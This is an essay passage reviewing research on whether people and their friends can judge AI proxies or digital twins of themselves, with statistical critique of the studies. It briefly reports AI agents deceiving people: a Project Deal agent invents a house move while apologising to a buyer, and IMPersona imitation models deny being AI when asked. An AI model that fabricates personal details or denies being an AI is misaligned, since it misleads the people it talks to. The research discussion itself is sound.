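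Vazire and Mehl mention similar medical cases. In one study of patients with heart failure, a spouse's confidence in the patient's ability to cope predicted who survived the next four years, even after the researchers accounted for the patient's own confidence. In another, spouses' ratings of a patient's hostility were related to the calcium in the patient's coronary arteries, but the patients' own ratings were not. However, a spouse's rating may partly reflect how ill the patient already looks.

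Most proxies write, so Connelly and Ones's results on text are also relevant. When two strangers had seen and heard someone doing something, their ratings of that person correlated at between 0.28 and 0.48, depending on the trait. When they had only read a text or exchanged messages online, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.23, though these figures come from only three or four small samples. Strangers seem to agree little about a person from text alone, but a friend who reads a proxy's message also has years of other evidence about the person.

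### What two views add

If a person and her friends are about equally accurate, asking both should still be better than asking only one, because they make different mistakes. The more their answers agree, the smaller the gain, and if they always agree, the second opinion adds nothing.

Suppose that two judges are equally accurate, that r is the accuracy correlation of each, and that a is the correlation between their ratings. The accuracy of the best weighted combination of the two, called the multiple correlation, is then

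R = √(2r² ÷ (1 + a))

In Vazire and Mehl's study, students' ratings of themselves and their informants' ratings of them each correlated with the students' behaviour at 0.26 on average, and with each other at 0.38. Combining the two sets of ratings gives a multiple correlation (R) with behaviour of √(2 × 0.26² ÷ 1.38), or about 0.31. R would have been 0.26 if the two sets had agreed perfectly, and about 0.37 if they had been unrelated.

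This calculation is only illustrative because it uses averages over 20 different activities. When Vazire and Mehl combined the ratings separately for each activity, the average was 0.33. Their figure is a little higher partly because they chose the best weights for each activity after seeing the data, which always makes a combination look somewhat better than it would on new people. For some activities, adding the informants' ratings hardly helped. For television watching, it raised the figure from 0.55 with the students' ratings alone to 0.57.

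An increase in correlation from 0.26 to 0.31 is modest. For two students picked at random, we can predict that the one with the higher rating does the activity more. If ratings and behaviour both follow bell curves, this prediction is right about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.26 and about 60% of the time at 0.31, compared with 50% for a random guess.

### How much weight these results can bear

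Figures like 58% are low partly because the recordings covered only four days, and a student who usually argues a lot may have had a quiet weekend. If one four-day stretch of a student's behaviour correlated at only 0.5 with another, an accuracy of 0.26 against the recordings would correspond to about 0.37 against the student's long-run habits. Students also had to compare themselves with "the average person", and they may have known their own habits well but been wrong about everyone else's. Vazire and Mehl suspect that both the students and their friends knew more than their ratings showed.

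Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audit* (2018), a post on a blog that criticises psychological research, goes further and argues that social psychologists have exaggerated how badly people know themselves. Many of the famous errors are about why people did something. In one old experiment, people chose a nightgown because it was the last one they looked at, then said they liked the texture. But someone can be wrong about why she prefers vanilla ice cream and still know that she prefers it, because she has seen herself order it many times. The post interprets Vazire's studies as showing that self-ratings and informants' ratings are equally good on average. That is a fair reading, and the post's argument applies fairly well to a person judging her own proxy. She may be right that she would not have bought something but wrong about why, so a false explanation is no reason to ignore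 her judgement.

The sample is a more serious limitation, because most of the students were 18 and had only recently left home. Vazire and Mehl point out that people may come to know their own behaviour better with age, because they have had more time to watch it. If so, a 50-year-old manager might know her habits better than her friends do, although they may have had longer to watch her too.

The recorder also picked up only sound. It could show that a student was on the phone but not that she was being generous, evasive or loyal. A proxy that writes to people in her name is more likely to get those things wrong than the amount of time she spends on the phone. In a later project, summarised on the grant-listing website Grantome, Vazire recorded and filmed people to compare neutral behaviour, such as talking, with behaviour such as bragging. Preliminary analyses suggested that people may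 misjudge their own moral behaviour and that people close to them may see things they miss. The asymmetry model predicts this, but preliminary analyses are weak support for it.

Vazire and Mehl had the students choose their own informants because they wanted the people who knew each student best. About a quarter of those nominated never answered, and the ones who did may have been more attentive friends. The results therefore show what well-chosen and willing friends know, and the classmates' ratings in Austria suggest that the results may not hold for people who are neither. A student may also have nominated people who see her as she sees herself, which would raise the agreement between the two sets of ratings and reduce what the informants could add. A company that asks its users to name friends who can check their proxies would face the same selection effects.

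For *A Consensus Statement on self-knowledge conceptualization, measurement, outcomes and changeability* (2026), Thielmann, Back and colleagues surveyed 17 experts in several rounds and brought them together for a three-day meeting. The experts agreed that how well people know themselves depends largely on the domain, and that measuring self-knowledge is a central difficulty. They agreed less on whether some people also know themselves better in general. Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026) gives the example of someone who can judge her mathematical skill accurately but does not know how she will react when emotions run high. A person's ability to judge her proxy's arithmetic is therefore not a good reason to trust her verdict on how it handles a quarrel.

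Even a perfect accuracy correlation would answer only part of the question, because Vazire and Mehl asked whether a student does something more than other people do. A person judging a proxy usually has to decide whether someone would do a particular thing in a particular situation, which requires knowing when they do it as well as how often. A brother may know that his sister argues more than most people without knowing whether she would argue with her landlord over a £40 charge, and she may not know either until she gets the bill.

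## How well can people judge an AI version of themselves?

Until the landlord's £40 charge arrives, the sister has to imagine how she would react to it. If her digital twin has already drafted a letter of complaint, she can read it and say whether she would send it. That should be easier, because people are usually better at recognising something than predicting it. But the draft also suggests an answer, which she may accept simply because it is reasonable and has her name at the bottom.

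### An AI profile of 20 employees

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) asked 20 employees of one large organisation to judge an AI's account of how they communicate. Each employee exported 90 days of meeting transcripts, group messages and direct messages. ASPECT, the researchers' profiling system, used a language model to rate the employee from 1 to 5 on the 92 statements of an established questionnaire, such as "I always have a lot to say" and "I choose my words with care". For each of the 23 traits the statements cover, the model searched the messages for examples and based its ratings on them. Before seeing these ratings, the employees rated themselves on the same statements, thinking only of how they behave at work.

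The two ratings were identical for 23.8% of the statements and differed by 1.39 points on average. This is only slightly better than chance, since two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match 20% of the time and differ by 1.6 points on average. The model did better at ranking statements by how well they suited an employee. The correlation between its ratings and an employee's, calculated across that person's 92 statements, averaged 0.39.

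The largest gap was in preciseness, which covers how structured, careful and concise someone is. The model rated employees 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves. Shang and colleagues think this is partly because people edit what they write at work, so their messages look more orderly than their thinking. The ratings for anger were much closer, partly because the model gave a low score by design when it found no example of a trait, and the employees mostly agreed that they rarely lose their temper at work.

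### What people changed when they saw the evidence

The employees then went through the traits one at a time, with the model's ratings, reasons and examples next to their own ratings. They gave feedback in 411 of these reviews. They agreed with the model in 141 and stood by their own rating in 142. They adopted the model's rating in 31 and compromised in 42, so they revised their view of themselves in just under 18% of the 411. The other 55 ended without a clear decision. These counts are approximate, and elsewhere the paper gives the number of compromises as 99, which would raise the share to about 32%.

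Some of the revisions look like real corrections. One employee had reported that they didn't often make people laugh, then read examples of times they had and said "thanks AI". Another admitted to underestimating how much they talked. The students in Vazire and Mehl's study had no chance to correct themselves this way, because they rated themselves without hearing their recordings.

But a revised rating shows only that the person found the evidence persuasive. The model had instructions to look for examples of each trait, and three months of messages probably contain a few examples of almost anything. One employee objected that a single worried message should not raise the rating for every statement about worrying to 5. Another asked whether the record held 75 short messages and one or two long ones, or the reverse, which someone would need to know before accepting that they are long-winded.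 A stricter study would also show people real examples chosen to support a false rating. If they revised their ratings just as often, the revisions would be weak evidence of accuracy.

Employees sometimes spotted the model's mistakes. It attributed other people's remarks to the person hosting a meeting, and it treated one employee's sarcastic line about dirty green walls as sentimental. Someone who had not been there might well have missed both.

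### Which replies sounded most like them?

Shang and colleagues also tested whether the profiles helped a model write in someone's name. They gave each employee ten imaginary work situations that mentioned the employee's own teams and tools. For each situation, the employee ranked three unlabelled replies and rated how well each matched the way they would communicate.

| Reply | What the model had besides the situation | Ranked first | Average rating (1 to 5) |
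|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Nothing | 32.5% | 3.09 |
| Self-report | A style description based on the employee's self-ratings | 25.0% | 2.95 |
| AI profile | A style description based on the AI's ratings, plus excerpts showing how the employee had behaved | 42.5% | 3.33 |

The replies based on the AI's ratings beat the replies based on people's self-ratings, but only the AI-profile replies also drew on excerpts from the employee's communication. The result therefore doesn't establish that the AI knew these people better than they knew themselves. A model that has seen how someone writes can copy their greetings and sentence length even if every rating in the profile is wrong. Shang and colleagues included the excerpts because their system produces its ratings from them. Testing a fourth reply, based on self-ratings and the same excerpts, would have separated the effect of the ratings from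 that of the excerpts.

The advantage over the generic replies was also small, barely reaching statistical significance in the ratings (p = 0.045) and not reaching it in the rankings. By one of the paper's classifications, ten employees preferred the AI-profile replies, four preferred the generic ones, two preferred the self-report ones, and four had no clear preference.

One of the four who preferred generic replies said of the personalised ones that "it is the wrong personal". This employee did not mind wearing a generic Halloween mask, but found the idea of a mask moulded badly to their own face "deeply uncomfortable". If many people react like this, their approval will not rise steadily as a proxy becomes more like them. A proxy that gets most of someone right could score lower than one that doesn't try to imitate them.

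There was also nothing to check the rankings against, because nobody knew what the employees would have written. One employee chose replies for being "safe" or the "corporate thing to do", which could be a prediction of what that employee would write or just an opinion about what sounds professional.

### Watching a twin on a date

People gave their twins higher marks in *CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inferred each participant's personality from a text adventure, in which the player might choose between mountains, a forest, a town and a beach, or settle an argument between two hikers. Twenty people then watched recordings of their twins on simulated speed dates, and ten others watched theirs answer interview questions. The dating group rated the faithfulness of their twins' behavior 5.6 out of 7 and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices. The interview group rated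 it 5.8 and agreed with 81%.

Ye and colleagues found that the dating score was significantly higher than 4, the middle of the scale. But a pleasant, articulate twin could score above 4 with almost anyone. The figures for agreement have a similar problem. If 81% of people would accept a certain job, a twin that always accepted it would agree with 81% of them, even if it used no information about them.

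Neither study had an own-versus-other control, which checks whether people rate their own twin higher than one built from someone else's data. If participants rated their own twins at 5.6 and other people's twins at 5.3, without knowing whose they were, only 0.3 points of the rating would reflect anything particular to the person. They would give the other 5.3 points to any competent twin.

The comparison should be with the twin of someone of similar age and occupation, because a 25-year-old nurse could easily reject the twin of a 60-year-old banker. If the researchers want to know whether the nurse's twin has captured her manner, they should also remove facts that identify her, such as her dog's name. The test can work even if she doesn't recognise her own twin. The German women gave their own disguised accents higher grades without recognising them, and a consistent preference for one's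 own twin would likewise show that it had captured something individual.

There is good reason to doubt that AI twins capture much about a person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of twins built from more than 500 of each person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, and the twins did only modestly better than a model with no information about the individual.

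The ASPECT results allow a rough check of the same kind. The correlation within each person's answers was 0.39, but one employee's profile would probably match another's self-ratings to some extent, because most people say they listen well and hardly anyone claims to have humiliated a colleague in front of a crowd. A more informative test is whether the employees the model rated highest on a trait also rated themselves highest. That correlation was 0.48 for expressiveness, 0.18 for preciseness and −0.03 for using flattery and similar tactics to make an impression. For the 23 narrower traits, it was often close to zero. With only 20 people, a correlation below about 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

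In a larger experiment, reported in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 people to talk to a chatbot with the persona of a generic counsellor or to one of two "self-clones", which imitated the participant's style and played their future self. People were more engaged, emotionally and intellectually, with the clones, and how believable they found the clone helped to explain the difference. This experiment has a related gap, because it compared the clones only with a counsellor. Another participant's clone, introduced as their own, might have engaged people just as well.

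### Descriptions that fit everyone

People often accept a description as personal when it would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes a classroom demonstration in which Bertram Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test. A week later, he handed each of them the same typed sketch with their own name on it. He had taken most of its 13 statements from an astrology book. The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and only five students gave it less than 4.

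On average, the students marked about ten of the 13 statements as true of themselves, and they may have been right. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they sometimes seriously doubt whether they have made the right decision, which is presumably true of all of them. Their mistake was to treat the statements' accuracy as evidence that the test had revealed something about them. Forer compares such statements to saying that an animal has two eyes, which is true of all vertebrates and so doesn't help tell them apart.

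The sample personality profile in CogniPair contains some statements like those in Forer's sketch, which included "Disciplined and self-controlled outside, you tend to be worrisome and insecure inside." The profile describes someone as "reserved in social situations but empathetic", and as uncomfortable with sudden changes but able to adapt through planning. A twin built from such a description may well seem familiar to most people who watch it.

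A generic reply can still be faithful. If a colleague asks for a file and the proxy answers "Sure, I'll send it this afternoon", that may be what the person would have written, because nearly anyone would. But her approval of fifty such replies is little evidence that the proxy could represent her well enough to handle her resignation. Her approval is informative mainly where she would act differently from other people, so a test should include such cases.

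Forer also found that the students' opinion of the test hardly depended on how much of the sketch they accepted. The most critical student marked only five statements as true and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still rated the test 4. Forer concluded that overall verdicts are more misleading than judgments of specific statements. Somebody checking a proxy should therefore judge its messages one by one, not whether it is "like me" overall.

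People can also misremember how much they approved of a description of themselves. Three weeks after Forer revealed the trick, 32 of the students wrote down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Eight remembered a lower rating than they had given, and none remembered a higher one. If a company waits until a proxy has embarrassed its users to ask whether they used to trust it, they will probably say they had doubts all along.

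The same effect appears with language models. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) describes how Chinese social-media users ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. They fit its general statements to their own lives and remember its successes, such as an apparent reference to changing schools in childhood, better than its failures. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people also found fictitious AI predictions more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive.

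Flattery could have influenced the ASPECT reviews too, since the model tended to overrate people on desirable traits. One employee decided they had been "a little harsh" on themselves about how structured they were, and another chose to "bump myself up". But one accepted a less flattering rating, conceding that the model was right to find more worry and sentimentality in their messages than they wanted to show at work. Employees also rejected the model's rating in 142 reviews, which suggests that people are harder to fool when they can inspect specific claims about their own behaviour.

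### Defending choices they did not make

People can also approve of a choice after the fact, even if they didn't make it. In choice blindness, people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the best-known experiments, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained their supposed preference, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had.

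A proxy could produce the same situation without any trickery. Suppose it turns down a conference for a woman who would have gone, and she finds the refusal in her sent mail a month later. She may remember that she was busy that spring and conclude that was why she declined. If someone then asks whether the proxy represents her well, she will count the refusal in its favour.

Choosing between strangers' faces is trivial, though, and she would probably notice if the proxy had turned down a job. A simple precaution is to have her write her own answer before she sees the proxy's, so that she has something to compare it with, as people do when they hear a real recording before judging a clone of their voice. This would also reduce the Forer effect, because she could no longer mistake a reasonable reply for the one she would have sent.

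### Judging an agent that bargains

An inaccurate imitation does its owner little harm if it only talks, but in Project Deal, an Anthropic marketplace where AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings, a poor agent could cost its owner money. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Agents running on the stronger model also completed about two more deals per person.

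The participants seemed content with their deals whichever model struck them. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale with the stronger model, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for an agent like this.

They rated only whether a deal favoured one side, so their nearly identical fairness ratings do not quite show that they failed to notice bad service. Selling a broken bike for $38 looks balanced to someone who doesn't know that another agent could have got $65 for it.

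The participants had more information when they ranked the results, because Anthropic showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. Seventeen of the 28 people whose model differed between the two mixed markets preferred the stronger model's results, but 20 would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment was too small to tell whether people had a modest ability to notice the better agent or none.

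The 11 who preferred the weaker model's results were not necessarily mistaken. The agents got different sets of goods, and someone might reasonably accept slightly worse prices to get a lamp they really wanted. Prices measure only part of how well an agent served its owner, and the owner knows more about the rest.

The stakes were also low, and participants might have examined the sale of a car more carefully. But outside an experiment, someone with a single agent sees only the deals it made. She has no other markets to compare them with, so she could be satisfied for years with an agent that sells everything too cheaply.

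### Reasons that only the person can give

The person can still catch some errors that nobody else would. While one agent in Project Deal was arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, it apologised for a slow reply and said life had been busy because of a move to a new home. Anthropic says this exchange included made-up details. A stranger would have no reason to doubt the story, but the owner would know whether they had moved.

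People also know things about their habits that others cannot observe. One employee in the ASPECT study talked a lot in meetings, as the model had detected, but said this did not mean they were comfortable doing so. Another said that colleagues' comments affected them emotionally but that they never showed it in writing. Counting messages could not have revealed either fact. The first employee's colleagues might have been as confident as the model that the employee was a natural talker.

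Such reasons can improve predictions as well. The model rated one employee as dominant in conversation, and the employee agreed that they behaved this way but explained that "part of my job is to direct the conversation". A proxy that treats this as a personality trait may start running a meeting that somebody else is chairing. If it knows the reason, it can stay quiet. People are sometimes wrong about why they do things, so a researcher should check the explanation, for example by looking at meetings in which the employee had a different role.

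Reports of discomfort, however, are hard to check. If someone says they dislike how much they talk in meetings, their transcripts can't prove them wrong. That dislike doesn't settle how much the proxy should talk, since the person may want it to copy the habit or to drop it. But a judge who never asks how they feel about the habit won't know there is a choice to make.

People can distinguish between a text that reflects who they are and one that reflects who they want to be, if researchers ask about each separately. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience. A language model then rewrote each account in the first person with a more constructive outlook. On five-point scales, participants rated the new version 0.61 points closer than their original to the person they wanted to be, but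 1.29 points further from the person they currently were. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points.

The fall in ownership is unsurprising, since a machine had written the new version and the tool was meant to change people's outlook rather than imitate them. Still, asking only whether they approved of the text would have hidden the difference between the other two answers. One participant said the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another objected to a sentence in which they "commit" to embracing their identity, because they did not feel confident enough to say that out loud.

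## Can friends and family recognise a faithful proxy?

A friend who read that rewritten account could not have known whether its author felt ready to "commit" to anything, but might well have noticed that the author doesn't normally write like that. Friends see a person's messages only from the outside, but they have usually seen a lot of them, so if anyone can tell a good imitation of that person's manner from a bad one, friends should be able to.

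Three teams tested this by giving people a mix of real and imitated messages from someone they knew. All three used models that were old by late 2026, so a current model would probably fool more friends. The experiments are therefore more useful as evidence about the judges than about how well current AI can imitate someone.

### Ranking six replies

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imitated one volunteer, who gave them about ten years of private messages. They built five versions of the imitation from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They fine-tuned one version on the messages, training it further to reply as the volunteer had. Two versions used the original model but looked up either relevant old messages or stored memories before each reply. The last two combined fine-tuning with these lookups.

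The volunteer also answered 60 prompts. Half were small talk, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked for opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading news. For each prompt, the judges ranked six shuffled replies, the volunteer's own and the five imitations, by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none of them was an immediate relative. Another five were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographics.

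The acquaintances ranked the volunteer's own reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers significantly preferred one imitation to the real replies. It used stored memories without fine-tuning, and the acquaintances had found the two versions without fine-tuning the least convincing of the five.

The replies to one prompt suggest a reason. Asked whether big or small cities appealed more, the volunteer answered "Big cities. You get to meet all kinds of people", and added only that there was more to be exposed to. The version the strangers liked also favoured big cities, but included a wish to sometimes "slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town". A stranger could easily find this balanced answer more thoughtful, but a friend may know that the volunteer rarely considers the other side.

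Brunet (2026) distinguishes fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness in *Identity from the Outside*, and points out that a system can have either without the other. The strangers could judge whether a reply seemed human and whether it suited someone with the volunteer's job and education, but they had no way of knowing how the volunteer writes.

*Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices* (Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan, 2025) found a similar reversal with speech. The researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their partner's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The people who knew the voices rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about the same. The strangers tended to rate the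 clones higher. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software smooths out accents and speaking styles, bringing them closer to what most listeners like. A language model that defaults to polite phrasing may do the same to someone's prose.

### Seven friends and 420 rankings

Guo and colleagues' result for acquaintances is less secure than it looks. The acquaintances preferred the real replies to the best imitation with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a preference at least that strong would turn up about six times in a thousand if they actually favoured neither. For the strangers' preference for an imitation, the p-value was about 0.00000005.

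Both figures come from tests that treat every ranking as a separate toss of a coin. But a friend who associates the volunteer with short replies will favour short replies all the way through, so that friend's sixtieth ranking adds much less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which such repetition shrinks the useful size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

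Here m is the number of judgments each person makes, and ρ is how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose each judge ranked the replies to all 60 prompts and ρ was only 0.05. The design effect would be 1 + 59 × 0.05, or 3.95, and the acquaintances' 420 rankings would be equivalent to about 106 independent ones. Their p-value would rise from 0.006 to about 0.10, which is no longer significant. The strangers' p-value would rise to about 0.004.

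The 0.05 is a guess, and the real value could be higher or lower. Still, a correction that might erase the friends' preference for the real person would not erase the strangers' preference for an imitation. Both findings concern a single volunteer. Friends might have more trouble recognising someone whose messages are blander, and strangers might like that person's real replies better.

### Three-minute chats

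Judges who chat with a proxy can ask follow-up questions, which judges who only rank replies can't do. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people chatted by text for three minutes at a time, either with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person. Twelve people took turns chatting as themselves and supplied the messages their imitations were based on. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties.

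Some conversation topics required personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, and others required hardly any, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. After each chat, the judge rated the other party from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"), then learned which it was before the next chat.

| Who was on the other end | Number of chats | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 285 | 70.5% |
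| Llama, fine-tuned on all available messages, with memories | 108 | 44.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all available messages, no memories | 93 | 42.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memories | 111 | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 94 | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a sample chat and memories | 96 | 25.0% |
| o1, with a sample chat and memories | 90 | 12.5% |
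| GPT-4o, with a sample chat and memories | 93 | 5.4% |

The best imitations came from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and less capable model than Claude, o1 or GPT-4o. It did better because Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the person's own messages, while the stronger models had only one sample conversation to learn the person's style from. The stronger models' replies were too polished and too eager. One judge caught Claude because it showed "way too much enthusiasm" to be the person it was imitating.

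As with voice clones, the best imitation's pass rate of 44.4% should be compared with the real person's 70.5%, not with 50%. Brunet proposes a measure that uses both pass rates, called the distinguishing advantage. It is twice the judge's accuracy minus one, ignoring the sign, so guessing gives 0 and a judge who is always right gives 1.

The figures in the table imply that a judge would correctly identify 70.5% of chats with the real person and 55.6% of chats with the best imitation. If the judge met both equally often, they would be right 63% of the time, a distinguishing advantage of 0.26. The advantage would be 0.46 against Claude and 0.65 against GPT-4o. Friends could detect the weak imitations fairly well, but they could detect the best one only slightly better than chance.

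### When friends reject the real person

In 84 of the 285 chats with the real person, someone who knew that person mistook them for an AI (a false rejection). If chats with the real person and chats with the best imitation were equally common, about 35% of "AI" verdicts would be about the real person.

The experiment's design probably made this mistake more likely. The judges knew that some of their partners would be machines, and about 72% of the chats were with one. They learned after every chat whether their partner was a machine, so they could gradually work out that "AI" was the safer guess. People who get a text from a friend in everyday life have no such reason for suspicion.

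That may change as proxies become common. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,768 people judged whether speech recordings were genuine. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a 2021 study, but only 64.1% of the genuine recordings, compared with 72.7% in the earlier study. The two studies used different recordings, and the listeners were not judging their friends, but the results are consistent with people becoming more willing to dismiss real speech as fake.

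Real people are also harder to recognise when the topic isn't personal. In the IMPersona chats, they scored an average of 5.05 out of 7 on personal topics and 4.39 on others. Anyone testing a proxy on friends should therefore slip in some of the person's own messages on the same topics. Without them, a friend who rejects three in ten proxy messages seems good at spotting the proxy, when she might have rejected just as many of the person's own.

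False rejection can harm the person even if no proxy is involved. In an experiment by Choudhury (2024), a company's employees tried to tell their chief executive's replies from those of an AI trained on the executive's past communications. They identified the AI's replies correctly 59% of the time. They found replies less helpful when they believed an AI had written them, regardless of who had. If an executive starts using a proxy, staff may take her own messages less seriously too.

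### A human impostor for comparison

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game, in which a judge joins a text chat with someone they know and an impostor. They have up to ten minutes to discuss an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper or a bomb in a museum. The rules forbid personal questions that would immediately identify the real person, such as what the judge gave them for a birthday.

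In the first study, humans played every role. In each of ten groups, three friends took turns as judge, real person and impostor, and the judges picked the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds. The real friend and the judge shared a cash prize if the judge guessed correctly, so both had a reason to want a correct guess.

In the second study, 20 friends who had known the lead author for two to 13 years played without knowing that an AI was involved. The system imitating him ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received a personality profile, a description of his writing style, a short autobiography and relevant extracts from his old messages. When the AI and a human friend both pretended to be him, the judges chose the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. When the AI played against the lead author himself, the judges chose the lead author in 13 of 20 rounds.

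None of these results differs significantly from chance. To reach significance, the judges would have had to make the same choice in at least 21 of the 30 rounds between humans, 9 of the 10 between AI and friend, or 15 of the 20 between AI and author. Even if friends could pick out the author 65% of the time, they would get 15 or more right in a 20-round experiment only about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting that much skill would require roughly 85 independent rounds. The results are therefore compatible both with friends being good judges and with friends guessing at random.

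The all-human rounds are still a reason to interpret a successful imitation cautiously. Human impostors, who had no archive to consult, fooled the judge in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), while the AI did so in 35% of its rounds against the author. The two figures involve different people and too few rounds to rank the impostors. But if a student can pass for a friend for ten minutes by copying their punctuation, an AI that passes may not have captured anything deep about the person either. Wellyanto and colleagues concede that the model might have done nearly as well from a prompt without the personal data, a possibility they did not test.

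The rounds against the author also had limitations. He was answering two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each. All the judges had already read some of the AI's messages in an earlier round, and half of them had spent that round imitating the author. The author had designed the system, described himself to it and recruited his friends, all men, as judges. Another person's friends might have reacted differently.

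Judges who were more confident were somewhat more likely to be right, but plenty were confident and wrong. In the all-human games, those who picked the right friend were 86% sure on average, and those who picked the impostor were 72% sure.

### What gave the imitations away

Friends often identified the AI because it sounded too much like the author. One complained about "the overuse of emojis". Another noticed it had opened with "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third said the author usually writes "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the AI used it far too early.

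A system that looks for someone's most distinctive habits will tend to exaggerate them. If a man writes "let's gooooo" once in every fifty messages, a description of his style will probably mention it, and a model that follows the description may use it in every chat. He might not object, because he knows he says it. His friends have a better sense of when he says it, because they receive his messages.

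They also noticed what the AI didn't do. One friend called it incompetent and got no answer, whereas the author "would've pushed back". The friend was judging the AI's behaviour more than its manner. The lack of an answer may also be due more to the instructions than to the model, since the prompt told the AI to stay on topic, which may have discouraged it from arguing.

Shared history helped the judges in some rounds. One judge recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but did not follow up on it. In another round, the AI brought up the Temple of Dendur, an exhibit in a New York museum, and the judge did not know whether the author had ever been to New York.

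Friends can overlook doubtful or contradictory claims if the tone is right. In one IMPersona chat, an imitation said it had bought a 4K camera and taken pictures of friends. The judge didn't remember the person being into photography but still gave it 6 out of 7 because the style matched. Another imitation said the number of classes it had skipped was "insane", then said it hadn't skipped any. The judge gave it a 7, partly for its attitude to humanities classes.

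The most reliable way to expose an imitation in those chats was to ask about something current that the models had no access to, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models denied it. But a question about the halftime show only detects a machine without internet access. It does not measure how closely a proxy resembles its owner. A proxy that can search the web and read its owner's calendar would pass, while a real friend who had missed the game might fail.

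Whether something is a machine and whether it resembles a particular person are separate questions. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners usually took a clone and the real voice for the same person, and they correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues asked their judges only whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so a judge who thought an imitation was obviously a machine but captured the person exactly had to mark it as a failure. That would be the wrong verdict on a proxy that is open about being one, since it does not need to pass as human.

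### Sounding right and deciding right

After the all-human games, Wellyanto and colleagues interviewed the players and sorted the clues they mentioned into 12 kinds. Most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as typos and emoji, and how conscientious and outgoing the person seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences.

Like most short chats, the one about an elephant on the roof perhaps gave little opportunity to learn what decisions the proxy would make. This limits what a friend's approval can establish. A friend might accept fifty messages about pizza and elephants from a woman's proxy without learning whether it would lend money to her brother.

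Guo and colleagues' prompts about opinions come closest to testing values. Fine-tuning helped mainly with small talk, where replies need to be short and casual in the right way, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. When one prompt asked what films the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned model answered "mysteries and sci-fi" and asked the question back, in a style close to the volunteer's. A version that looked up old messages mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, but its wording was less distinctive.

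A proxy can therefore match a person's tone but get their opinion wrong, or the reverse, and a single ranking mixes the two. It would be more informative to ask friends separately whether a message sounds like the person and whether the person would take that position. Even then, they would be judging what the person is likely to think, which is different from what the person would endorse on reflection. A husband who easily recognises his wife's texts may not know which treatment she would want if she were seriously ill.

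The length of the test also matters. Brunet conjectures that brief exchanges mainly test style and disposition, longer ones test memory, and those lasting months test how a person changes with experience. Nobody has run such a test for months, but the idea is plausible. A proxy that sounds like a man in January may still make cheerful jokes about his wife in June, after their divorce. His friends would notice immediately, though they might have accepted the same jokes in a ten-minute chat in January.

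### Are the closest people the best judges?

Wellyanto and colleagues write that "the most discerning judges are the ones closest to the person", but their results don't show it. Players rated their closeness to each other on a five-point scale. The closest group, at 4.5, got all three of its rounds wrong, while two groups at 4.0 got all of theirs right. This may be because a close friend is also a better impostor, which cancels out the advantage of being a better judge.

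That explanation does not apply when the impostor is an AI, yet closeness did not predict the judges' choices in those rounds either. In the rounds between the AI and a friend, the correlation between closeness and choosing the supposed author was −0.08. In the rounds between the AI and the author, the correlation between closeness and choosing the real author was 0.11. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, because it had so few rounds and all the judges were already the author's friends.

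IMPersona is a better test because it had more judges, and they ranged from people who barely knew the person to close family. How often judges texted the person and how much experience they had with AI significantly predicted how well they could detect imitations, but how close they were to the person did not. Even siblings and close friends struggled if they rarely texted the person.

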